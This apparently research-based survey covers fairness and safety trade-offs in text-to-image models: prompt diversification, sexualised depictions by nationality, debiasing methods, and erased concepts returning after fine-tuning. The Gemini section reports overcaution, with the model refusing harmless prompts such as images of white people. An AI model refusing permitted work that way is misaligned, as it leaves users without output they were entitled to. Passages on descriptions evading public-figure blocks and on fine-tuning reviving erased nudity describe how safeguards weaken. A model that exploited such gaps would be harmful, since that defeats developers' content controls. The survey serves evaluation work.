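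In OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system, ChatGPT expands the user's request into a longer prompt, and DALL·E 3 receives only that prompt. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe people more diversely when the request left their characteristics open. This raised the score for how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted from 60.8 to 64.0. Passing the prompts through a second language model raised it as high as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because the extra step added delay and complexity. The released system therefore had about a fifth of the largest improvement OpenAI had measured.

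Early versions also suffered from what OpenAI calls over-grounding, in which the rewriting changes details or adds unnecessary ones. In one example, the prompt described tiny potato kings ruling over a land of potato farms, and the rewrite placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. A rule based only on missing gender and ethnicity words can easily make this mistake, because a prompt for a scene without people also lacks those words.

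An added word can also change parts of the picture it wasn't meant to affect. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park, the blurred scenery behind him changed too. In another test, the prompt described a female violinist next to a male guitarist and gave an ethnicity only for the guitarist. When he was described as "Asian", the violinist also looked Asian, but when he was described as "African", she didn't look African. So the people in the images may not be balanced even when the added words are.

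The same rewriting step restricts content by replacing public figures' names with descriptions, but a description can partly undo the restriction. ChatGPT turned a request for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit into one for "a well-respected elderly black politician". OpenAI gives this as an example of how the early system sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt had not named. The new wording keeps Mandela's ethnicity, age and profession, which may be enough for the model to draw his face. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a filter on finished images. On 500 prompts likely to produce public figures, the released system still drew one 0.7% of the time and refused 62.8% of the requests.

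### What group words bring with them

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues tested how strongly Stable Diffusion associates nationalities with nudity in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using prompts of the form "japanese body", and counted those in which NudeNet detected exposed genitals. The rate was over 75% for Japan and 35% on average. The training data had a similar skew. Of the 100 training images CLIP placed closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

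The word "body" invites nudity, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a prompt like "a Japanese doctor" would produce it. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data. They used a much less suggestive prompt, "a front-facing photo of a woman from Venezuela", and its equivalents for other countries. A detector scored each image from 0 to 1 for being "sexy", meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic.

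| Person in the prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Man | 0.04 |
| Person | 0.06 |
| Woman | 0.26 |
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

Changing "person" to "woman" quadruples the score, and adding "from Colombia" then nearly triples it. A diversification system makes this kind of change. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, so adding these nationalities would give users more sexualised images and more blacked-out ones.

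The exact scores are unreliable. The detector gives each image probabilities for five categories that total 1, but the average "sexy" and "neutral" scores for Colombia add up to 1.24, so they can't both be plain averages over the same images. The paper also lists Egyptian women among the heavily sexualised groups, although they score lower than American women in its table. The general pattern is more credible because Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the images. Most images of American and European women were headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women accentuated breasts and hips.

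Japan has the highest rate in the first study and the lowest score in this table. The prompts, detectors and model versions all differ, so it is hard to say why. A developer can't rely on a fixed list of risky nationalities and has to test the wording the system will add.

Later Stable Diffusion models can have similar problems. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (Becker, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that SDXL-Turbo produced explicit images in 75% of runs with "Asian body", 65% with "Japanese body", 20% with "Nigerian body" and 3% with "German body".

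Both teams also tried to steer generation away from nudity, with mixed effects on equality. Schramowski and colleagues used safety guidance with a written list of unwanted concepts. At a strong setting, the average nudity rate across countries fell to 9.25%, and Japan's fell to 12.0%, going from more than twice the average to 1.3 times. But countries whose images had more nudity before the change still tended to have more afterwards (rank correlation 0.52).

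Becker and colleagues instead adjusted the random starting noise in 50 small steps to make the picture match a description of sexual images less closely. One version of this method cut the rate to 19% for "Japanese body" and 3% for "Nigerian body". The gap between the two rates shrank from 45 percentage points to 16, but their ratio rose from about three to about six, so whether the model became fairer depends on which measure a developer cares about.

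The problem extends beyond sexual content. Schneider and Hagendorff found that ten Stable Diffusion models showed Black people disproportionately often in violent contexts. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people from the Global South looked for harmful output, and participants from Karnataka and Punjab in India reported unrequested pictures of child labour.

Recent evidence on sexualisation is less systematic. *Going PLACES* also found that models often produced sexual content from harmless prompts, including one about two people sharing an umbrella. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), however, people tended to rate images of women from neutral prompts as less sexualised than images from negatively worded prompts, and as less sexualised than images of men from positively or negatively worded prompts. An adjective describing someone's looks can therefore affect how sexualised an image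 seems as much as gender does.

Safety tests with neutral prompts may also miss the groups that diversification will add. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* generated 3,200 images from phrases such as "a person, photorealistic" with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and more than 96% of the people appeared white. A safety test on such prompts would mostly check pictures of white people, so if the company then began adding other ethnicities, it would release many pictures of a kind the test had hardly covered.

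### How a better mix can raise the block rate

Even a method that leaves the depiction of each group unchanged can affect safety figures. Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter blocks 20% of a model's images of women and 5% of its images of men, for any of the reasons that make block rates unequal. If $p$ is the share of women among the generated images, the total block rate is

$$B = 0.20\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

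At first, 10% of the images show women, and the filter blocks 6.5% of all images. After the developer debiases the model so that half its images show women, the filter blocks 12.5%.

| Per 1,000 images | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Women generated | 100 | 500 |
| Women blocked | 20 | 100 |
| Men blocked | 45 | 25 |
| Total blocked | 65 | 125 |
| Women's share of what users see | 8.6% | 45.7% |

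Debiasing doesn't change how the model draws women or how it draws men, but a safety team that tracked only the total would see it nearly double and might conclude that debiasing had made the model worse. More explicit images will also reach users if the filter misses a fixed share of them and if women's higher block rate reflects more explicit images rather than false alarms.

The mix that users see is also slightly off target. To get an even split after filtering, the developer would have to generate 54.3% women, which would raise the block rate further, to 13.1%. This correction would not fix the cause of the unequal block rates.

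### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app is the best-known case of diversification producing false pictures. Google stopped the app from drawing people three weeks after launching an image feature based on its Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over historically inaccurate images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to draw white people.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained for Google that two things had gone wrong. One was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google wanted a range because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. This tuning accounts for the images of the Vikings and the soldiers.

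The other failure came from content restriction. Over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. This excess caution is the more likely cause of the missing pictures of white people. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any group, and that a prompt such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get an accurate answer.

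Google didn't explain in its statement how the tuning worked, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini rewrote prompts as DALL·E 3 did. Google also didn't say whether one measure affected the other. The work on diversity may have made the model treat ethnicity words as sensitive, but nobody outside Google can check this. The episode shows that both measures can fail in the same product, but this is weaker evidence of a conflict than a measured interaction would be.

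The two failures can still make each other worse for a user. Someone who gets an unsuitable picture can normally correct it by naming the kind of person they want. If the system refuses prompts that name that group, the user can't correct the picture.

The Viking problem is also hard to avoid with a simple rule. "A Viking" contains no word for ethnicity, so a rule like OpenAI's from 2022 would treat it the same way as "firefighter". The system has to work out from the setting what kind of people belong there. An ordinary safety filter wouldn't catch the error either, because it detects content such as nudity or violence, not historically impossible faces.

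Diversification can also overshoot in ordinary scenes. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared plain prompts for occupations with prompts written to increase diversity. With the diversity prompts, DALL·E 3 drew only women as CEOs and software engineers, and Grok-2 Image drew few or no white people in several occupations. FLUX changed much less, so an instruction that is too strong for one model can be too weak for another.

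### Changing the person without changing the house

Methods that work inside the model can have similar side effects. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with "face of successful man with his house". The original model generated men from a narrow range of ethnic backgrounds. With UCE or Interpret Diffusion, another debiasing method, it generated more Black and Indian men, but the material and style of the houses also changed. Some groups appeared in front of poor or run-down homes, yet a classifier that counted only faces would have recorded an improvement.

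Newer models make such associations too. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) generated 8,000 images of objects such as cars, laptops and sofas with five models, including GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and Flux.2 Pro. Only some of the prompts mentioned a demographic group. Mentioning elderly people or women changed the objects most, and mentioning middle-aged or white people changed them least.

To limit the damage, Park and colleagues developed Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA). It leaves the model's own weights alone and adds an extra option to some of the cross-attention layers:

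$$\text{softmax}\left(\left[\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}},\; A_a\right]\right)[V, V_a]$$

The square brackets join lists together. Each region of the image can now attend to a group $a$, such as "Asian", with values $V_a$, as well as to the words of the prompt. A small network takes the unfinished image as input and predicts the scores $A_a$, which should be high where the person is and close to zero elsewhere.

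The small network learns this from pictures made by the original model:

1. The model generates images from prompts such as "a female person", and a separate program marks which pixels show people.
2. The network sees a noisy version of one of these pictures together with the matching prompt. The picture and the prompt already agree, so training penalises any extra attention to "female".
3. It then sees the noisy picture with a conflicting prompt, such as one for a man. Now it has to add enough of "female" to recover the original woman. Training counts mistakes only inside the marked region and penalises extra attention outside it.

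When a user requests a picture, the program picks a group at random, each equally likely, and switches on that group's scores. It no longer needs the marked regions.

Park and colleagues tested EFA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 36 occupations. They measured imbalance as the largest gap between any group's share and an equal share, scaled so that 0 means perfect balance and 1 means everyone belongs to one group. With four ethnic groups, an imbalance of 0.06 means the group with the largest gap is 4.5 percentage points from 25%. The table shows the ethnicity results. The first two columns of figures come from prompts that name a background, such as a carpenter in a workshop, and the last comes from captions of scenes without people.

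| Method | Imbalance | Change in background (LPIPS) | Change in scenes without people (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.55 | – | – |
| UCE | 0.41 | 0.189 | 5.16 |
| Fine-tuning for fairness | 0.37 | 0.226 | 4.12 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.23 | 0.334 | 21.66 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.13 |

The last column compares each method's pictures with the original model's, so a lower FID means less change. The older debiasing methods changed even pictures with no people in them. The fine-tuning method's paper, *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), reports other side effects, such as some unnatural-looking faces and an apparently weaker likeness of Snoop Dogg.

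EFA largely solves the problem of the changing house, at least in this older model. But it may not prevent sexualisation, because clothes and bare skin lie inside the region that shows a person, which EFA is free to change. Its training pictures of "a female person" also come from the original model, so they could carry over the way women are dressed in that model's images. A separate score for the whole image suggests that EFA mostly preserves clothing, but the main experiments don't include a nudity detector.

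EFA also lacks a way to determine when to diversify. It draws a group at random for each picture, so a developer who applied it to every prompt would get historically inaccurate Vikings, as Google did. A practical system would need both a method that changes only the person and a way to recognise requests that already state or imply who the person should be.

### Rewarding a model for balance

One of the newest debiasing methods appears in Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, which also offers a benchmark. The benchmark uses neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" and prompts with one of nine loaded adjectives, including "successful", "poor" and "aggressive". For each kind of prompt, it combines the entropy of gender, age and ethnicity into a score that reaches 1 when every group has an equal share. The final score is

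$$\text{MGBI} = \sqrt{\text{ID}\times \text{CA}_{0.1}}$$

ID is the score on neutral prompts. $\text{CA}_{0.1}$ is the tenth-percentile score on the adjectives, which is close to the worst. Multiplying them keeps a good result on one from hiding a bad result on the other.

SDXL had the highest ID of the eight models tested, 0.82, but its $\text{CA}_{0.1}$ was only 0.29. It draws a varied set of people when the prompt is neutral, but a less varied set when an adjective evokes a stereotype. FLUX.1 had the best overall result, with an ID of 0.69 and a $\text{CA}_{0.1}$ of 0.67. A company that tested the models only on neutral prompts would wrongly pick SDXL as the fairest.

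The debiasing method, Fair-GRPO, trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the outputs it wants more of. The model generates $N$ images for one prompt, and classifiers label the people in them. If $N_k$ of the images show group $k$, each of those images gets a basic reward of

$$r = \log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}$$

Suppose eight out of ten images show men. Each image of a man gets a reward of $\log(2/8)$, or about −1.4, and each image of a woman gets about +1.4. With an even split, both rewards are zero. The method adjusts the formula for attributes with more than two groups and sums the rewards for gender, age and ethnicity. A penalty for moving too far from the original model protects image quality.

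Fair-GRPO raised the overall score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.52 to 0.68, while UCE raised it to 0.58. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fair-GRPO reached 0.79 and EFA reached 0.71. UCE scored 0.65, almost unchanged from the original model. UCE did much better on occupations in the EFA study, so the benefit of debiasing one kind of prompt may not carry over to others. Fair-GRPO did not worsen the match between images and prompts, which rose slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from 0.2288 to 0.2317.

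The fairness reward depends on who appears in an image, so an image of a woman in a suit and one of a woman in underwear receive the same reward. If the easiest way for the model to generate more women is to generate more sexualised women, the fairness reward doesn't discourage this. The penalty for deviating from the original model may discourage it, but the original model can have the same tendency. Chen and colleagues measure fairness and image quality in their main experiments, and neither measure would reveal the problem.

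A perfect score requires equal shares of each ethnic group even for the prompt "an aggressive person", which can conflict with a content policy just as equal shares for "a person stealing" can. The reward also works with unequal shares, so developers can choose another target.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have measured unsafe output from the same model before and after debiasing, which would directly test whether diversification brings back blocked content. Several studies come close. *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) proposes one method for both fairness and safety, but tests fairness on prompts about professions and safety on I2P's risky prompts. *RespoDiff* (2025) also scores the two goals in separate experiments. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) cuts one measure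 of gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26 and evaluates the results for fairness and image quality.

The joint UCE edit does not fill the gap either, because it combined debiasing with the erasure of nudity and 100 artists.

A direct test would need to separate two possible causes. Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the images before debiasing and $s_g$ the share of that group's images that are unsafe. With $p'_g$ and $s'_g$ as the same quantities afterwards, the change in the total unsafe share is

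$$\sum_g (p'_g-p_g)\,s_g + \sum_g p'_g\,(s'_g-s_g)$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the mix of people, and the second is the effect of changing how the model draws each group. Suppose that 4% of a model's pictures of women and 1% of its pictures of men are explicit. Raising women from 10% to 50% of the images would raise the explicit share from 1.3% to 2.5% through the mix alone. If researchers then measured 3.5%, the extra percentage point would come from the debiasing method's effect on how the model draws each group. A less disruptive method could remove that point, but the rest of the increase would remain until the developer changed how the model draws women.

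The choice of prompts would matter as much as the arithmetic. Headshots would hide much of the problem because they show little of the body. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) has a more suitable set of prompts for full-body photos, which vary by gender, ethnicity (six groups) and everyday activity, such as eating an orange. Researchers could run the versions that name no ethnicity through a debiased model and compare the results with those for versions that name one. They would also have to check a sample of the images by hand, because nudity detectors may flag women too readily.

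## When later training undoes an earlier edit

Developers usually change a model in stages. A company might erase nudity from its model before release, debias it after complaints about its pictures of doctors, and later train it on a new drawing style. Each new step alters weights that earlier steps altered, so it can unintentionally undo their effects.

### Hidden and removed concepts

A model that no longer draws churches may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may keep that ability but no longer connect it to the word "church". *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case destruction and the second avoidance. The researchers erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, then probed each edited model for traces of the erased concept.

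After erasure with UCE, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures made from ordinary prompts and 71.2% under the most revealing probe. For the attack-resistant method STEREO, the figures were 0% and 6.3%. But STEREO did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised only 52.8% of the time, against 75% for UCE. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, also conclude that UCE and the fine-tuning method ESD mostly suppress concepts without removing them, but they trained the models specifically to bring the concepts back, which is a harsher test than ordinary use.

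So a developer who wants to protect the model's other abilities has a reason to choose avoidance, and then the unwanted ability stays in the weights. A two-dimensional example shows how harmless training can reconnect it. Suppose again that embeddings have two numbers and that the original matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The developer erases the concept $(1,0)$, which gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

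A harmless concept, $(0.6,0.8)$, now comes out as $(0,0.8)$. Somebody then trains the model on ordinary pictures of the harmless concept, which require the full output $(0.6,0.8)$. Gradient descent reaches this with the smallest possible change to the matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends the erased concept $(1,0)$ to $(0.36,0)$, so training has restored 36% of it, even though the training pictures contained nothing the developer had banned. The share is 36% because the overlap between the erased concept and the harmless one used in training is 0.6, and $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Training on a harmless concept at right angles to the erased one would have restored none of it.

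Here, whichever step comes last succeeds fully and worsens the result of the other. If the harmless training comes first, it changes nothing, because the original matrix already gives the right output. The erasure then removes $(1,0)$ completely and leaves the harmless concept at $(0,0.8)$.

### Concept resurgence

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) coined the term "concept resurgence" for the return of erased content after unrelated training. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models on harmless material of the same general kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of ten others. After erasing hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, they trained with prompts that had never produced an inappropriate picture in earlier tests. Most runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices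 and leaves the existing weights unchanged.

The table shows how often classifiers still found the erased content, before and after the harmless training. MACE combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 28% → 32% |
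| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 65% → 67% |

Training on other celebrities or objects reversed most of the erasure by ESD and EraseDiff. UCE appears almost unaffected, but in the last column it had erased little to begin with. The researchers had picked test prompts that produced inappropriate pictures at least 70% of the time, and after UCE's edit 65% of the pictures were still inappropriate.

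In these results, whether an edit hid a concept or destroyed it did not reliably predict whether the concept returned. Lu and colleagues report that UCE leaves plenty of traces, yet it held up best under harmless training. EraseDiff did the most general damage of the five methods in the earlier comparison of nudity edits, but later training mostly undid its erasures. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE benefits from directly rewriting what a particular word contributes. That would help much more with a celebrity's name, which training on other celebrities hardly affects, than with violence, which no single word controls.

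Erased content can also appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In one example, a model whose erased objects included cars went through harmless training and then drew a car when asked for an airplane. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, and only with some methods, but a test that uses only prompts naming the erased concept would miss it.

The paper backs its experiments with a proof about a much simpler model, which predicts the noise in a picture as $Wx_t$. Here $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ is a training picture $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$. Erasure has set the output of $W$ to zero in the directions that stand for the concept, and $P_C$ is the projection onto those directions. The gradient, which tells further training how to change $W$, then has this component there:

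$$2P_C\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Wx_t-\epsilon)\,x_t^T\bigr]=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pictures and noise. The result is not zero, so training begins to rebuild what the erasure removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps with the erased concept. In this model, though, the new pictures drop out of the result, leaving only the noise, which covers every direction. The proof is therefore a poor guide to which training pictures are risky. The model also has no prompts, so it can't represent a broken link between a word and an ability.

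### Debiasing and content restriction under the same training

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both a debiasing edit and an unsafe-content edit, so theirs is the most useful of these studies for a developer with several goals. They compared four versions of each model: the original, an edited one, a fine-tuned one, and one edited and then fine-tuned. The version that was only fine-tuned is an important control, because fine-tuning alone can change who appears in the pictures or how explicit the pictures are.

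Most of the fine-tuning used 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. The team either trained all the weights or used LoRA or DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They also used DreamBooth to teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 particular pets and objects.

UCE supplied the debiasing edit, which the team checked on six professions with 30 pictures each. The paper defines its gender score as a distance from an even split, but the numbers make much more sense as the share of one gender. The debiased model averages 0.55, for instance, which is nearly balanced as a share and badly skewed as a distance. On that reading, the average distances from an even split, in percentage points, are:

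| Later training | Model without the edit | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 5 |
| All weights | 27 | 13 |
| DoRA | 21 | 10 |
| LoRA | 29 | 14 |
| DreamBooth | 29 | 10 |

The debiased model became less balanced after later training but stayed much closer to an even split than the control did. The real loss may be smaller than it appears in the table, because with 30 pictures per profession, even a perfectly balanced model would miss an even split by about 7 points on average by chance.

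The DreamBooth row also suggests that the test is noisy. He and colleagues say their version freezes the whole model and stores the new pet or object in a new token. That should hardly change pictures of lawyers and hairdressers, yet the debiased model's distance doubled.

To assess unsafe content, the researchers themselves judged pictures generated from 50 of the risky I2P prompts. They separately counted the pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker had blacked out. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, had no blacked-out pictures.

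| Model and later training | Unsafe, no edit | Unsafe, edited | Blacked out, no edit | Blacked out, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, none | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, all weights | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA | 14 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, DoRA | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, none | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fine-tuned | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

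At first, the edit cut unsafe pictures from ten to two. After further training, the edited Stable Diffusion models produced at most three fewer than their controls, so the edit's effect looks almost completely lost.

The blacked-out pictures make this much less certain. If they also count as unsafe, training all the weights leaves 18 unsafe pictures without the edit and 8 with it, while DoRA leaves 16 and 5. By that count, the edit held up well under both methods, and only LoRA eroded it. He and colleagues treat the drop in blacked-out pictures as a further safety failure, because the filter no longer triggers where it should. But once nothing was blacked out, they rated 39 and 42 of the 50 pictures safe, compared with 36 before the later training.

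The comparison is cleaner in FLUX, where the safety edit's advantage over the control shrank from eight pictures to two, about a quarter of its original size. In Stable Diffusion, debiasing kept roughly half to three quarters of its advantage. This suggests that debiasing survives later training better, but a rise from three unsafe pictures to seven out of 50 could easily be chance, and nobody tested debiasing on FLUX.

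The paper's data don't fully support its practical advice. It recommends LoRA or DreamBooth for preserving edits, although after LoRA training the debiased model was least balanced and the content-edited model produced the most unsafe images. It also ranks UCE above ReFACT, which edits the text encoder to change facts, such as which man appears for "the Prince of Wales". This ranking means little because the two methods were used for different tasks. ReFACT's edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 still worked in 75% to 84% of cases after LoRA or DoRA training.

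### Four photographs of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* allows a comparison between content restriction and style suppression. Its authors erased nudity, Van Gogh's style or guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then taught the model one particular dog from four photographs. They used DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, another technique for adding a new subject. These are the failure rates for UCE on ordinary prompts:

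| Erased concept | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Guns | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Teaching the model about a dog roughly doubled the failure rate for nudity but barely changed it for Van Gogh. This may be because the Van Gogh prompts contain his name, which is the word UCE edits, while the nudity prompts include phrases such as "Greek goddess posing for a painter", which don't mention nudity. Some of the increase may be harmless, since the full list of exposures that count as nudity includes bare feet and armpits.

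ESD's failure rate for nudity fell from 44% to 34% after Custom Diffusion but rose after the other two techniques.

The paper's explanation is that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, keep producing nearly the same output throughout fine-tuning. After erasure and further training, these stable heads end up closer to the original model than other heads, so an edit stored in them may be easy to lose. The proposed method, SHACE, freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, which forces the edit into other parts of the network. After DreamBooth, SHACE's failure rate for guns was 6%, compared with 34% for the same method with no frozen heads.

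But freezing either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones gave 4%. Freezing the stable heads did better under one adversarial attack, with a failure rate of 16%, compared with 42% for the random heads and 38% for the least stable ones. Most of that gap existed before the dog training, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%, respectively. Freezing some heads clearly helped, but the experiment gives little reason to think their stability made the difference.

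### What this means for debiasing after a content edit

Researchers have fairly well established that later fine-tuning can weaken erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues and *Erased but Recoverable* both found this, using different methods, concepts and training pictures. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also cites work by George and colleagues in which training on arbitrary concepts revived erased content with every method they examined. The effect ranges from almost nothing to almost complete reversal, and nearly all the evidence comes from older versions of Stable Diffusion.

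None of these experiments tested whether debiasing weakens erasure. Their later training used celebrities, objects, cartoons and a dog. There is some reason to expect debiasing to weaken erasure more, because it changes how the model draws people, and that concept overlaps with nudity far more than the concept of a dog does. In the two-dimensional example, more of the erased concept returns when the overlap is greater.

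The danger probably also depends on where a debiasing method gets its targets. UCE calculates them from the current weights. In the example, every output of the erased matrix has a zero in the first position, so targets calculated from it can't reintroduce the erased concept. This protection is weaker for real nudity edits, which redirect a word and leave the underlying ability in place. Fine-tuning on new photographs of people doesn't have this protection. A method that penalises distance from an earlier model could pull the weights back towards nudity if the developer uses the version from before the content edit as the reference, rather than the edited version.

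The joint UCE edit is weak evidence that debiasing and nudity reduction can coexist. It made all the changes in one calculation, so we can't infer from it what happens when debiasing follows nudity reduction.

None of these studies tried both orders, so they don't establish which is safer. The results of He and colleagues weakly favor debiasing first and restricting content last, because debiasing seemed to survive further training better. But the content edit can itself ruin the balance, as SalUn's nudity edit did, though UCE's did not. The best order may therefore depend on the pair of methods. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same two edits in both orders, compare the results with a joint edit and with each edit alone, and measure both goals every time.

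### Re-testing every goal after every change

Without a reliable rule about order, a developer has to run the tests for nudity, demographic balance and artists' styles after each change to the weights, even if the change was only meant to add a drawing style or a customer's product. Quality scores can't replace these tests, because safety can drop while image quality and adherence to the prompt remain high. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for models that undergo harmless fine-tuning, calls this "silent safety failure".

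The tests need enough pictures to detect a moderate loss of the earlier edit's effect. A developer needs about 430 independent pictures from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe pictures from 5% to 10%, far more than the 50 that He and colleagues could label by hand. It also helps to save the pictures before any output filter is applied, since a change in what the filter blocks can look like a change in the model. Some prompts should be unrelated to the erased concept, to catch cases such as the model drawing a car instead of an airplane.

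If a test fails, the developer can reapply the lost edit, but this changes the weights again and requires the same checks. For example, reapplying an edit that removes nudity could disturb the balance that the debiasing step achieved. UCE does worse when edits are made one after another, so it may be better to return to a saved copy of the original model and make all the edits together.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check every version before users see it. Once it releases the weights, other people can change the model, and most of them have no reason to suspect that fine-tuning it on pictures of their dog could restore its ability to generate nudity. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer must make erasure permanent or whether responsibility passes to whoever fine-tunes the model, but they leave the question open. In the meantime, a developer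 could fine-tune a few copies on harmless pictures before release and publish how much of each edit survived.

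## What suppressing artists' styles does to other styles and to people

Judging by the experiment with the dog photographs, an artist's style stays erased more reliably than nudity does. The harder problem with suppressing a style is that it can damage other artists' styles too, as an edit aimed at Van Gogh can do to Manet's and Renoir's. In one benchmark, that edit also left several models worse at drawing Darwin.

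### Why erasing one artist affects others

Most methods redirect the artist's name to something more general, such as "art". UCE does this by recalculating matrices, and Concept Ablation does it by fine-tuning.

ESD pushes the model away from the name instead. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, write out its training target. Let $\epsilon^*(x_t)$ be the original model's noise prediction for a noisy picture $x_t$ with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon^*(x_t,c)$ its prediction with the artist's name $c$. After training, the prediction for the name should be

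$$\epsilon^*(x_t)-\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon^*(x_t,c)-\epsilon^*(x_t)\bigr)$$

The published version leaves the name out of the prediction that ESD trains, probably by mistake. The bracket contains everything the name adds to a picture, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training pushes the model away from it. For Van Gogh, that includes his characteristic swirls but also visible brushstrokes, which many other painters also use.

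Redirection has a similar problem. Suppose a developer makes the smallest possible change to a matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ that sends the artist's embedding $c$ to a new output $v^*$, with no preserve list. The output for another artist, with embedding $d$, then changes by

$$\frac{c^Td}{c^Tc}\,\bigl(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c\bigr)$$

If the embeddings of two artists' names have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, erasing one artist's style moves the other artist's output 80% as far as the erased artist's, in the same direction. The damage depends on how similar the embeddings are and how far the replacement is from the original style.

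### Style erasure in EMMA

The best evidence comes from EMMA, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It measures lost styles and demographic bias in the same edited models. It covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Five of its 13 metrics test whether a concept is gone, and two test whether the model can still generate other concepts. The rest cover computing requirements, image quality, and gender and ethnic bias.

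Wei and colleagues erased one artist at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then requested pictures in the styles of that artist, ten randomly chosen others and the five that ChatGPT named as most similar. They used a classifier trained on 129 styles to identify the style of each picture. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the requested style. For the erased artist, the paper instead reports how often it did not.

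| Style requested | Unedited | Concept Ablation | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased artist, by name | 67.8% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Erased artist, short description | 18.6% | 13.5% | 6.5% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Erased artist, long description | 10.9% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Similar artists, by name | 68.7% | 27.7% | 20.0% | 30.2% | 58.1% |
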